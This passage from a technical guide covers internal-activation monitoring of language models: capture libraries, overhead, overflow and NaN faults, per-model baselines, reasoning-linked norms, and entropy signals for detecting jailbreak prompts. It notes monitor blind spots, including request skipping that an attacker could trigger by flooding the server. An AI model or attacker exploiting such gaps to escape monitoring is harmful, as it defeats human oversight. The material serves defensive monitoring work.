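2. **Ring buffer.** The copies go into a fixed block of GPU memory that the software fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. A second, smaller ring holds a short record for each copy with its location, its length and a flag that marks it as complete. The processor can check these records without interrupting the GPU.
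3. **Asynchronous export.** A separate thread on the processor waits until enough copies are ready, then moves them to main memory in one batch while the GPU works on the next tokens. It matches each copy with its request, token positions and shape, which the software listed in the same order before the pass began. Finally it sends the result to a database.

Yu and colleagues timed single steps of Qwen3-1.7B on 64 prompts of 128 tokens each. The figures are the extra time relative to running without any readings:

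| Method | Prefill | Generating one token |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transformers' built-in option | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |
| DMI-Lib without its ring buffer | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |

The built-in option is much worse during prefill because that step produces the states of all 128 tokens in each prompt at once. Without the ring buffer, DMI-Lib falls back on Python functions, and nearly all of the added time comes from disrupted computation rather than moving data.

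DMI-Lib's developers measured its overhead at 0.4 to 6.8% over whole offline runs with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and at about 6% on average in online serving at moderate load.

The overhead stays low only while data leaves the GPU as fast as it arrives. When the team switched on all 325 hook points, including attention patterns, in a prefill-only test, running time rose by 575 to 726%. A larger ring only delayed the slowdown. The operator can record fewer values, accept the delay, or let DMI-Lib skip recording some requests. Skipping cut the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test, but it is the dangerous choice for a safety monitor because the model still answers the skipped requests and nothing checks them. An attacker could cause skipping by flooding the server.

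According to its project page, ProjectDMX's DMI is a research preview that supports Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2-family models. The page does not list Gemma 3 or Qwen3.5.

### Hooks that change the output, and values they cannot reach

A hook that only copies values can still change what the model computes. Compilers merge neighbouring operations and may keep the intermediate results in a 32-bit format. A hook between two such operations forces the GPU to store the intermediate value, often in 16 bits, and the rounding can alter later results.

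Yu and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B's output in vLLM with and without each hook. With 16-bit numbers (bfloat16, or BF16), hooks on the queries and keys changed the output, while hooks on the attention values, the attention output, the feed-forward network and the final logits left it bit-for-bit identical. With 32-bit numbers, none of the hooks changed the output. An operator can repeat this check by comparing logits on a few dozen prompts with the hooks on and off.

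Hooks cannot reach the attention scores or weights when a model runs fast attention code such as FlashAttention. As ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* explains, this code computes them in small blocks and never stores the full table. An operator who wants attention entropy can switch to the slower "eager" implementation, which does store the table, or use vLLM Hook, which saves queries and keys and recomputes the weights for selected heads afterwards.

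Full attention tables are also large. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so at 2 bytes per number, a 1,000-token prompt produces about 900 MB of attention tables, compared with 57 MB of hidden states.

### How much data the readings produce

A model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, produces the following amount of hidden-state data in 16-bit (2-byte) numbers:

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes per token}$$

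Storing ten 4-byte statistics for each of 32 layers takes 32 × 10 × 4 = 1,280 bytes per token, about 205 times less than storing the raw states. The WildChat conversations in Yu and colleagues' tests averaged 647 tokens, including prompt and reply. An exchange of that length takes 170 MB as raw states or 0.8 MB as statistics, so a 1 TB disk would hold about 5,900 exchanges in raw form or 1.2 million as statistics. Schmitt-Ulms gives a comparable figure of 268 MB for raw states from only four layers of Qwen3-8B over 8,000 tokens.

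It is therefore more efficient to compute the statistics on the GPU and move only the results. vLLM Hook can reduce hidden states to a mean or a norm, but it does so after capturing the full vectors, which saves storage without reducing copying. A hook that fetches each statistic separately also makes the GPU wait at every layer, even though each transfer is tiny. Collecting all the statistics in one small array on the GPU and copying it once per pass avoids this. For layer updates and cosines, the code must also keep the previous layer's vector until the next one is ready.

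*Debugging Weights and Activations with quant_logger* (PyTorch, 2026) shows a prototype tool that logs the largest absolute value, mean and standard deviation at each linear layer, a matrix multiplication within the model. These readings don't cover the residual stream, so an operator would still need hooks on whole layers to measure it.

An operator who discards the raw vectors can no longer train a probe on them, compute the participation ratio, measure how far a state points along a refusal direction, or recompute a cosine without its largest coordinate. If the operator has kept the tokens and the exact model version, replaying the tokens through the model can recreate the vectors closely. The vectors cannot be recovered if privacy rules required deleting the text.

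STONIC stores only four vectors for each layer and for the final normalization: those of the last prompt token, the first reply token and the last reply token, plus the average over the reply. For the 8-billion-parameter example, this takes 1.1 MB per reply, regardless of the reply's length.

### What to log with each reading

A norm of 300 at layer 12 means little without the settings that produced it. Most of the following come from the forum reply on LIMEN:

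| Setting | What to record, and why |
|---|---|
| Model and tokenizer revision | The exact version identifier, because the files behind a model's name can change |
| Chat template | Its version and the final token IDs, because the template adds tokens around the user's text |
| Token position | Which token, or which average, and whether it includes template markers |
| Layer numbering | Whether 0 means the embedding or the first layer |
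| Normalization | Whether the reading comes before or after rescaling |
| Number format | The format of the weights, the computation and the stored reading; compressing the weights can also shift readings |
| Attention implementation | Eager or fused, because they round differently |
| Stage | Prefill, generation or replay |
| Software and hardware | Library versions and GPU model |

Normalization causes the most trouble at the last layer. vLLM exports that layer's state before the final normalization. In Transformers, the last hidden state returned may come from before or after it, depending on the model. An operator who compares the outputs of the two libraries could see a sharp drop in the norm at the last layer and wrongly attribute it to the model.

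The same layer number can also correspond to different relative depths in different models. Layer 20 is about 70% of the way through Qwen3-1.7B but 56% of the way through a 36-layer model, so STONIC reports depth as a fraction.

### When a number is too large for its format

The largest value the 16-bit format FP16 can hold is 65,504. Chen and colleagues' peak of 245,760 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 is almost four times that, so a harmless prompt can cause an overflow in FP16. BF16 also uses 16 bits and has about the same range as 32-bit numbers (FP32), but it is less precise than FP16. Near 245,760, neighbouring BF16 values are 1,024 apart, so a layer that adds 400 to such a coordinate leaves it unchanged.

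The forum reply describes an overflow in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which normally uses BF16, when its writer ran it in FP16 on an older graphics card. A pass without any deliberate damage produced non-finite hidden states, and switching to FP32 fixed it. Chen and colleagues' peak for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7,968, is well inside the FP16 range. The overflow may have started in an intermediate result inside a layer, so a low peak in the residual stream does not guarantee that FP16 is safe.

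An overflowing value becomes infinity. At the next rescaling, the computer divides infinity by infinity, which gives NaN ("not a number"). The NaN then spreads to the token's other coordinates and, through attention, to later tokens. In standard floating-point arithmetic, the test "NaN is greater than the threshold" is false, so a simple alarm does not go off even though its readings are meaningless. The code should check that every reading is finite before scoring it, and report any non-finite reading as a separate kind of fault.

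Overflow can also happen in the monitoring code while the model runs correctly. Computing a norm means squaring each coordinate, and 256 squared is 65,536, which is too large for FP16. Chen and colleagues' largest value in Qwen3.5-0.8B was 122, and the sum of the squares of five coordinates that size would also exceed the FP16 limit. Converting the vector to FP32 before squaring prevents this.

Saving the results can also cause overflow. STONIC averages vectors in FP32 but stores the average in FP16, which would turn a coordinate of Gemma 3's peak size into infinity. NumPy, the common Python library for numerical arrays, has no built-in BF16 type, so operators have to convert BF16 states to export them. Converting to FP32 doubles the file size but preserves every value.

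## What normal readings look like, and why they differ between models

Normal readings can differ greatly between working models, as the comparison of Qwen3.5-0.8B with Gemma 3 showed. Within one model, they also vary by layer and token. An operator needs to know these differences before treating any reading as a warning.

### Why norms grow with depth

When a layer adds an update $u$ to a hidden state $x$, the squared norm changes as follows:

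$$\|x+u\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2\,x\cdot u + \|u\|^2$$

The last term is never negative, so the norm shrinks only when the update points far enough against the existing state for the middle term to outweigh it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that the update tends instead to align with the existing state, because each layer computes its update from the stream itself.

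How fast the norm grows depends on how large the updates are. If 16 updates of length 1 are at right angles to one another, their sum has a norm of 4. If each update is instead half as long as the current state and at right angles to it, the norm grows by about 12% per layer, or by a factor of about 23 over 28 layers.

Growth rates vary a lot between models. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small (about 11% per layer), 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B (about 8%) and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base (about 33%). GPT-2 small and Qwen3-8B-Base have nearly the same total growth but very different rates, so a growth figure is of little use without the layers it covers. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) report in *LayerRoPE* that the norm often grows by several orders of magnitude from the embedding to the last layers. Across 16 models from nine families, they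 found that the learned weights in the rescaling steps also change systematically with depth. The growth is normal in a working model, whether it helps the model mark which layer it is in, as they conclude, or is a defect, as most earlier work treats it.

Csordás and colleagues measured every layer of Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems. The size of the update relative to the stream was steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The cosine between update and stream was near zero at the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative until the middle, and positive after that. So in this model, a large relative update is normal in the last few layers but would be unusual just after the middle. The team found that later layers contribute less in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families generally, but an operator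 would still need to measure where the drop falls in a small model.

Relative updates also differ between tokens in the same text. A layer receives a rescaled copy of the hidden state, without the original norm, so it can match the size of its output only to the average token. A token with an unusually large hidden state therefore gets updates that are small relative to that state, even when nothing is wrong.

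### Massive activations

The largest readings can appear after a single layer rather than growing gradually, as Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B they emerge in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. A short sentence gives about 40,000 values at a middle layer, of which at most four are massive. These always occur in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, and the median of all the values was 0.2.

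In the test devised by Sun and colleagues, an activation is massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median over all tokens. Chen and colleagues use the median within a single token instead, which can change the result. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails the single-token version. In the survey's figures, however, only a tenth of the values at that location exceed 1.37, so with a median over all tokens the ratio would exceed 5,000 and the model would pass.

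Massive activations change little with the input. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6%. In LLaMA2-13B the variation was about 1%. Coordinates of ordinary size varied by more than their own average. Sun and colleagues then changed the massive values during a run:

| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
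|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive values set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Massive values set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero caused no loss in performance. The model depends on the massive values but barely uses their small variations, so they work like constants. Removing a huge coordinate can therefore still harm the model, even though Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates were not the most important for predictions.

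These constants probably serve a purpose in attention. A head's weights must add up to 1, so even when nothing in the text is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere. After massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them. Sun and colleagues suggest that the first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, and that punctuation suits it because it has little meaning to lose. Low attention entropy in many heads is therefore normal.

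The tokens that carry massive activations differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token carries them, while in Mixtral-8x7B, words such as "and" and "of" can too. The prompt format also affects which tokens carry them. *House of Cards* (2024) found them in Mistral-7B at the first full stop when the text had no start marker, a special token that some software puts before every text. When the marker was present, it carried them instead. Qwen3-4B has no start marker, so *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* concludes that its massive activations must come from the model's processing of the input rather than from one fixed embedding.

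Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that the first token's norm peaks at 310 times the ordinary level at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, but at only 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. Even the smaller spike distorted their results when they averaged hidden states over all tokens to measure how similar the layers of 16 models were to one another. Gemma-3-12B was on the opposite side of their reference value from every other model, but moved to the same side when they left out the first token or scaled all tokens' hidden states to the same norm.

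### Peaks in 27 open checkpoints

The broadest evidence on normal peaks is the survey by Chen and colleagues. It covers 24 main checkpoints from eight families, plus three instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 for comparison. All of them processed the same 5,000 texts, which each family's own tokenizer had split into tokens:

| Type of text | Number |
|---|---:|
| Mathematics and science | 850 |
| Code | 850 |
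| English web pages | 850 |
| Encyclopedias, books, questions and answers | 850 |
| Chinese | 400 |
| Other languages | 300 |
| More English or mixed web pages | 900 |

The texts averaged about 3,900 tokens each and totaled about 19.5 million. The hooks read six places: the embedding, the hidden state after each layer, the attention output, the feed-forward network's output, the gate inside the feed-forward network, and the output of the final normalization. At each place, the code recorded the statistics already mentioned, plus the RMS, the mean absolute value and the minimum.

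A single unusual text could determine the maximum, so the team repeated the scan on random subsets of the texts for four models. With 1,000 texts, the maximum varied by at most about 10% between repeats. An operator can therefore find the maximum's order of magnitude without scanning all 5,000 texts.

The survey gives the following values for dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) of up to 9 billion parameters, with Gemma-3-27B-it for comparison. The ratios are calculated from its figures.

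| Model | Largest absolute value | Median in the same token | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 | 1.50 | 1,104 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,650 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14,208 | 4.19 | 3,391 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,625 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 245,760 | 86.5 | 2,841 |
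| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,318 |

For models that pass the test, the values come from one representative layer, so the peak over the whole model can be higher. The survey counts 20 of the 24 main checkpoints as passing, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, although their listed ratios are only 59 and about 740. The values that made them pass may come from other tokens, but the count of 20 is somewhat uncertain.

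The residual stream held the highest value in 22 of the 24 models. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the peak was in the output of the final normalization, so the model's hidden states never exceeded 122 on these texts.

Peaks usually rise with model size within a family, though Gemma-2-9B has a lower peak than Gemma-2-2B. Size is a poor predictor of the peak across families or generations. Among the Qwen models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the peak rose from 13,248 in Qwen2.5 to 17,664 in Qwen3, then fell to 956 in Qwen3.5. Gemma's peaks rose steeply from the second generation to the third, but part of that rise could come from instruction tuning, because the survey compared base Gemma 2 models with instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models.

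Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks, had lower peaks than dense models in both direct comparisons. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 1,512, 23.4 times lower than the dense Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached 132, 14.0 times lower than the dense Qwen3.5-27B. This is weak evidence because there are only two pairs, both from Alibaba, which may also have trained the models in each pair differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture-of-experts model, but its listed peak is 43,008.

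Chen and colleagues describe two patterns across depth, which they judged by eye from plots rather than by a numerical rule. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, the largest value jumps in an early or middle layer and then stays high for many layers. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it grows more smoothly and often peaks late. The jump is simple for a monitor to check because it should occur at the same layer on every text.

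Instruction tuning left the peak of Qwen2.5-1.5B unchanged at 7,968, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's peak by only 0.5%, and lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's peak from 30,848 to 22,144. The tuning mostly affected late layers, while the high values in the middle layers stayed where they were, so the overall peak is a poor way to tell a tuned small model from its base version. Further pretraining raised the peak modestly. Across four checkpoints of Ling-mini, it rose 34%, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

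The survey was about compressing models to low-precision numbers, not about safety. It used general documents of at most 4,096 tokens, so its results do not cover jailbreak attempts, long agent runs or very long conversations.

### Direction and length

The distance between the hidden states $x$ and $y$ from two inputs splits exactly into a part due to length and a part due to direction:

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \left(\|x\|-\|y\|\right)^2 + 2\,\|x\|\,\|y\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

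Here $\theta$ is the angle between them. If the norms are 64 and 65 and the cosine is 0.8, the length part is 1 and the direction part is 1,664.

Guda argues that hidden states generally have similar norms and differ mainly in direction, as random vectors with many coordinates do. If 4,096 coordinates were independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the vector's norm would be about 64 and would vary by only about 0.7, or 1%. Guda reports that hidden states fit this pattern in 18 models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. In experiments that altered the hidden states, direction affected the models' behaviour but magnitude did not. Guda also cites a separate study by Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), in which rotating hidden states damaged language modelling far more than changing their length by a matching amount.

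The theory alone is not conclusive, because real coordinates are neither independent nor similar in size. A token with a massive activation has a steady norm because its one or two dominant coordinates are nearly constant, not because thousands of small variations cancel out. The rescaling steps act on a copy of the hidden state, so they don't hold its norm steady either. They do make its length matter less than its direction, because doubling a hidden state leaves the next attention step's input unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the rescaling formula.

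All of Guda's models have at least 7 billion parameters, so operators of smaller models should check the result with the formula above. The comparison must use the same layer and token position, because the first token's activation vector can be hundreds of times longer than its neighbours'. Repeating the comparison without the largest coordinate is also worthwhile.

If the result holds, norm-based alarms have a narrow use. Norms in normal operation vary so little at a fixed layer and position that a tight threshold is possible. It should catch gross faults such as an overflow, a missing start marker or damaged weights, but will probably miss most differences in what a prompt asks for. Small differences in norm may still carry some information, for example about whether a model is reasoning, but this needs to be tested on each model.

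### How to measure a baseline

Many properties of a model affect its readings, so the operator has to measure normal values on the exact checkpoint that will run, with the same prompt template and number format.

1. **Collect clean texts of each expected type.** For a coding assistant, that means code, questions about code and tool output, in every language its users write. The type of text can change even the number of massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, a text with no full stop or line break has two instead of four.
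2. **Separate the token positions.** Keep individual ranges for the first token, the template's markers, punctuation, ordinary tokens and the last prompt token.
3. **Record a range for each layer.** Use the median and the outer percentiles, not the mean. List the massive activations separately, with their layer, token, coordinate and usual value.
4. **Repeat on another sample of clean texts.** If the ranges move noticeably, the sample is too small or too mixed.

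In the early layers, hidden states at the last token mostly reflect which token it is. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, ran 450 questions through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the final question mark. The average cosine similarity between different questions' hidden states at the last token fell from 1.0 to 0.6 over the layers with the question mark, and rose from 0.0 to 0.6 without it. An alarm calibrated only on prompts that end in a question mark could therefore go off when a user leaves it out.

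A threshold set for one model family should never be reused for another. An alarm at 1,000 would suit Qwen3.5-9B, whose peak in the survey was 956, but on Qwen3-8B it would go off on almost every text. An alarm at 20,000 would suit Qwen3-8B, but the peak in Qwen3.5-9B could grow twentyfold without setting it off. The same applies to a new generation or a retrained copy within a family, where the late layers can change even if the peak does not.

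## What simple statistics reveal about the model's state

Researchers have linked larger activation norms to reasoning, and harmful requests to a steady trend in entropy along the prompt. An operator can already see the model's output probabilities, so another question is whether internal readings add any information.

### Larger norms during reasoning

*The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that the activation norm shows how intensively a model is reasoning. According to its poster, the paper was a spotlight at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

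To test the claim, they used sparse autoencoders to measure reasoning separately. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The team trained one for every layer, using answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. They had the model answer each question twice, once with written reasoning and once directly. At each layer, they labeled the directions whose weights rose most with written reasoning "reasoning features".

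In Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the weights of the top five reasoning features and the average norm over the reply's tokens both stayed low for about three quarters of the layers and then rose sharply. The rank correlation between the two across layers was 0.85 to 0.88 in three Qwen3 models and 0.84 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each data point is a layer rather than a reply. Activation norms grow with depth in most working models, so they will correlate with almost anything else that grows with depth.

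The comparison between the two kinds of reply is more direct. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, norms were consistently higher with written reasoning, and in Qwen3-4B the gap widened towards the last layers. For Qwen3-4B and the Llama model, the team also split the average hidden state in the last quarter of layers into a base part, with a norm of 186.1, and a part that reasoning adds, with a norm of 116.9. The cosine between the parts was 0.057, so they were nearly at right angles. Their sum has a norm of

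$$\sqrt{186.1^2 + 116.9^2 + 2 \times 0.057 \times 186.1 \times 116.9} \approx 225$$

which is 21% more than the base part alone. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem: if reasoning adds a component at right angles to the rest, the rise in squared norm sets upper and lower bounds on the total weight of the reasoning features. The right-angle assumption does most of the work in the proof, and it holds less well early in the model, where the cosine was 0.31 at layer 5. The theorem also concerns the norm of an average vector, whereas a monitor would normally record the norms of individual tokens.

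Some of the difference may come from word choice. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, the tokens with high norms were mostly connectives such as "if", "then", "so" and "but", which are common in written reasoning. Comparing the same word in both kinds of reply would help separate the two explanations. The team also found that the norm of a reply, summed over all its tokens, was larger on competition mathematics than on MMLU-Pro, but a longer reply gets a higher total even if its individual norms are ordinary.

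In all these comparisons, the reasoning was visible in the text. They do not test whether a norm can reveal reasoning the model has not written down, which would be most useful to a safety monitor.

The paper sets a separate threshold for each reply rather than a fixed cut-off, because typical norms differed between sets of questions. The method flags a token if its norm exceeds the upper quartile of the norms in the current reply by at least 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. With quartiles of 200 and 240, the threshold is 240 + 1.5 × 40 = 300. This needs no calibration set, but it finds only tokens that stand out within a reply. If every token had an unusually high norm, few would cross the threshold.

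### Suppressing the high-norm tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models depend on their high-norm states by multiplying selected hidden states in the last quarter of the layers by 0.1. They selected either the states with the largest norms or the same share at random. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The last model in the table is a Llama that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning texts.

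| Model | Unchanged | Top 1% by norm | Random 1% | Top 5% by norm | Random 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 24.9% | 70.6% | 0.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.4% | 70.4% | 83.3% | 45.0% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 83.8% | 89.5% | 45.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.1% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 33.6% | 61.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 88.3% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 80.1% | 85.9% |

Suppressing high-norm states did more damage in every case, so the models depend on them, though the size of the effect varies a lot. At 5%, the gap between the two methods was 31 points in Qwen3-8B but 6 in the Llama model, where reasoning features become distinct only in the last few layers.

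The test does not show that these states are specifically about reasoning, because a model that can no longer write coherent text will fail at any task. In one example, the team suppressed 91 of 2,048 tokens, chosen by norm, and the reply broke down into fragments and repeated symbols. When the team suppressed 271 random tokens instead, the text was garbled but still reached the right answer. Accuracy also fell on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. In Qwen3-1.7B, it dropped from 55.9% to 12.1% when the team suppressed the top 1%, and to 39.9% when they suppressed a random 1%.

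Multiplying a state by 0.1 also increases the influence of later layers relative to earlier ones. Later layers rescale their input, so their updates stay roughly the usual size. Because the state they add to is only a tenth as long, these updates outweigh much of what the earlier layers contributed.

### Entropy trends in harmful prompts

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. They ran each prompt once through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B or Gemma-7b and computed the logit-lens entropy of every token at eight layers. They then measured whether entropy tended to rise or fall along the prompt.

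The two main kinds of trend measure were Kendall's τ and monotonicity. Kendall's τ is the share of all pairs of positions in which entropy rises from the earlier position to the later one, minus the share in which it falls. Monotonicity is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in a chosen direction. If the entropies of four tokens are 5, 4, 6 and 3, two of the six pairs rise and four fall, so τ is −0.33. Two of the three steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.67.

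Harmful prompts had a falling trend in Llama and Qwen3 but a rising one in Gemma. The method requires no trained classifier, but an operator still needs labelled examples to learn which direction indicates a harmful prompt.

The team compared three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with two sets of harmless prompts (UltraChat and part of WildJailbreak). The table gives the mean AUROC over the six pairings.

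| Reading | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monotonicity, about 69% of the way through | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, about 69% of the way through | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Kendall's τ, final layer | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.458 |

The trends were more consistent across models than average entropy was. For distinguishing UltraChat from AdvBench, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.889 in Qwen3, higher than τ's, but only 0.669 in Llama and 0.617 in Gemma.

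Entropy at the final layer is computed from the model's ordinary output probabilities, so the last row shows what an operator could get without reading hidden states. In Qwen3, the middle layer adds almost nothing. Its τ is only 0.009 higher than the final layer's, and its monotonicity is 0.941 compared with 0.929. But in Gemma the signal disappears at the final layer, so reading the middle layer is useful there.

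When the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, where they resemble harmful ones in style, mean AUROC for monotonicity dropped to 0.348 in Llama, 0.347 in Qwen3 and 0.436 in Gemma. With harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, it was 0.090 in Llama, so the harmless prompt received the more "harmful" score in about 91% of pairs. A reversal this strong suggests that monotonicity follows how a prompt is written. Nikolenko and colleagues also conclude that it reflects a prompt's structure and not whether its meaning is harmful. They attribute the drop to overlap between the two kinds of prompt, but overlap alone would give an AUROC near 0.5.

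Prompt length could be part of the explanation, since entropy may fall over the first few tokens as context builds up, and those tokens make up more of a short prompt. The team leaves comparisons with length and perplexity to future work. The norm of the hidden states could also contribute, because the paper's formula for the logit lens omits the final rescaling. If the code omits it too, hidden states with larger norms produce larger differences between logits and so lower entropy, and a trend in the norm along the prompt would look like a trend in entropy.

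The team did not check whether any prompt made a model comply, so the AUROCs measure how well the trend detects harmful requests, not successful jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b are base models, so the signal in them cannot come from a trained refusal. Chat models may behave differently.

### Removing the effect of output confidence

In the last quarter of layers, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 between the norm and the entropy of the final output. They take this as support for their claim, because output entropy is often high at important steps in a model's reasoning. But the correlation also means that the norm may partly duplicate information an operator can get from the output.

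*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tests for this kind of overlap. It concerns next-token error, not unsafe behaviour. Carmichael calculated the loss for every token in a set of Wikipedia articles. The loss is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. He then trained a linear probe on the hidden states to recognize tokens whose loss was higher than the model's confidence (the probability it gave the most likely next token) and activation norm would suggest.

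A probe score could correlate with loss merely because both follow confidence. Partial correlation removes that shared part:

1. Rank all tokens by probe score, by loss and by confidence.
2. Fit a line that predicts each token's probe-score rank from its confidence rank, and keep the errors of the prediction.
3. Do the same for the loss ranks.
4. Correlate the two sets of errors.

For a probe score $s$, loss $l$ and one control $c$, the result is

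$$r_{sl \cdot c} = \frac{r_{sl} - r_{sc}\,r_{lc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{lc}^2)}}$$

where each $r$ on the right is an ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. Suppose a probe score has a correlation of 0.5 with loss and −0.6 with confidence, and loss has a correlation of −0.8 with confidence. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.48) / (0.8 × 0.6), or 0.04, so the probe has almost nothing to add. If the score's correlation with confidence were only −0.3, the partial correlation would be 0.45.

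Pythia is a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. Carmichael reports the following correlations between probe score and loss under different controls.

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
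| Confidence, norm and output entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and norm removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, with a range from 43.8% to 75.8%. In the three models shown, confidence accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, keeping a partial correlation of 0.093. Its raw correlation must have been about 0.38, so an operator who checked only that number would have thought the probe worked.

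Adding output entropy as a further control more than halves the result for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.240 to 0.103, and Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as too low to count as a signal. An operator who has the logits can calculate output entropy with very little computation, so it belongs among the controls.

Carmichael also tried a stricter control than confidence, a small neural network trained to predict loss from the final layer's hidden state. When Carmichael controlled for this network's predictions as well as confidence and norm, the middle-layer probe still had a correlation of 0.140 in GPT-2 and 0.137 in Qwen2.5-7B. The middle layers therefore seem to contain some information that the network could not recover from the final layer, though the remaining correlations are small.

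### Why two of the hand-made statistics had to score near zero

On layer 11 of GPT-2 124M, Carmichael compared the trained probe with four statistics that need no training:

| Reading | Partial correlation with loss |
|---|---:|
| Trained linear probe | 0.282 |
| Activation norm | −0.002 |
| Sum of squared coordinates | −0.010 |
| Active ratio (roughly, the share of coordinates that are active) | −0.057 |
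| Activation entropy (roughly, how evenly activity is spread) | −0.110 |

He concludes that hand-made statistics lose their signal once confidence and norm are controlled for. For the first two, the norm and the sum of squares, this result follows almost entirely from the method, because the norm is one of the controls. Predicting the norm's ranks from themselves leaves no error except rounding, so the formula above becomes zero divided by zero. The sum of squares is the square of the norm, so it ranks tokens in the same order if it comes from the same hidden state. Both would have scored near zero even if the norm had been an excellent predictor of loss.

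The earlier table gives better evidence about the norm, because controlling for the norm alone left GPT-2's correlation at 0.514. The correlation would have changed if the norm had closely followed both the probe score and the loss. The norm is therefore probably a weak predictor of next-token error in this model, although opposing effects could have cancelled out. A direct test would correlate the norm with loss while controlling only for confidence and output entropy.

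The other two results are real tests, but they come from one layer of one small, old model. The correlation of −0.110 is also not zero, and with its sign reversed, activation entropy does about as well in GPT-2 as the trained probe does in Pythia 410M. The comparison doesn't show how hand-made statistics perform in current models, or how well a whole layer profile or a combination of statistics would work.

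### Which models keep the signal

In some models, almost no signal remains after controlling for confidence and norm. Carmichael treats values of 0.15 or less as a lost signal and values of 0.21 or more as a healthy one.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Partial correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
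| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 | 32 | 0.313 |

The signal remained in all six Qwen2.5 models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with values between 0.21 and 0.28. Phi-3 Mini scored 0.300, and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.191, which falls between the two thresholds.

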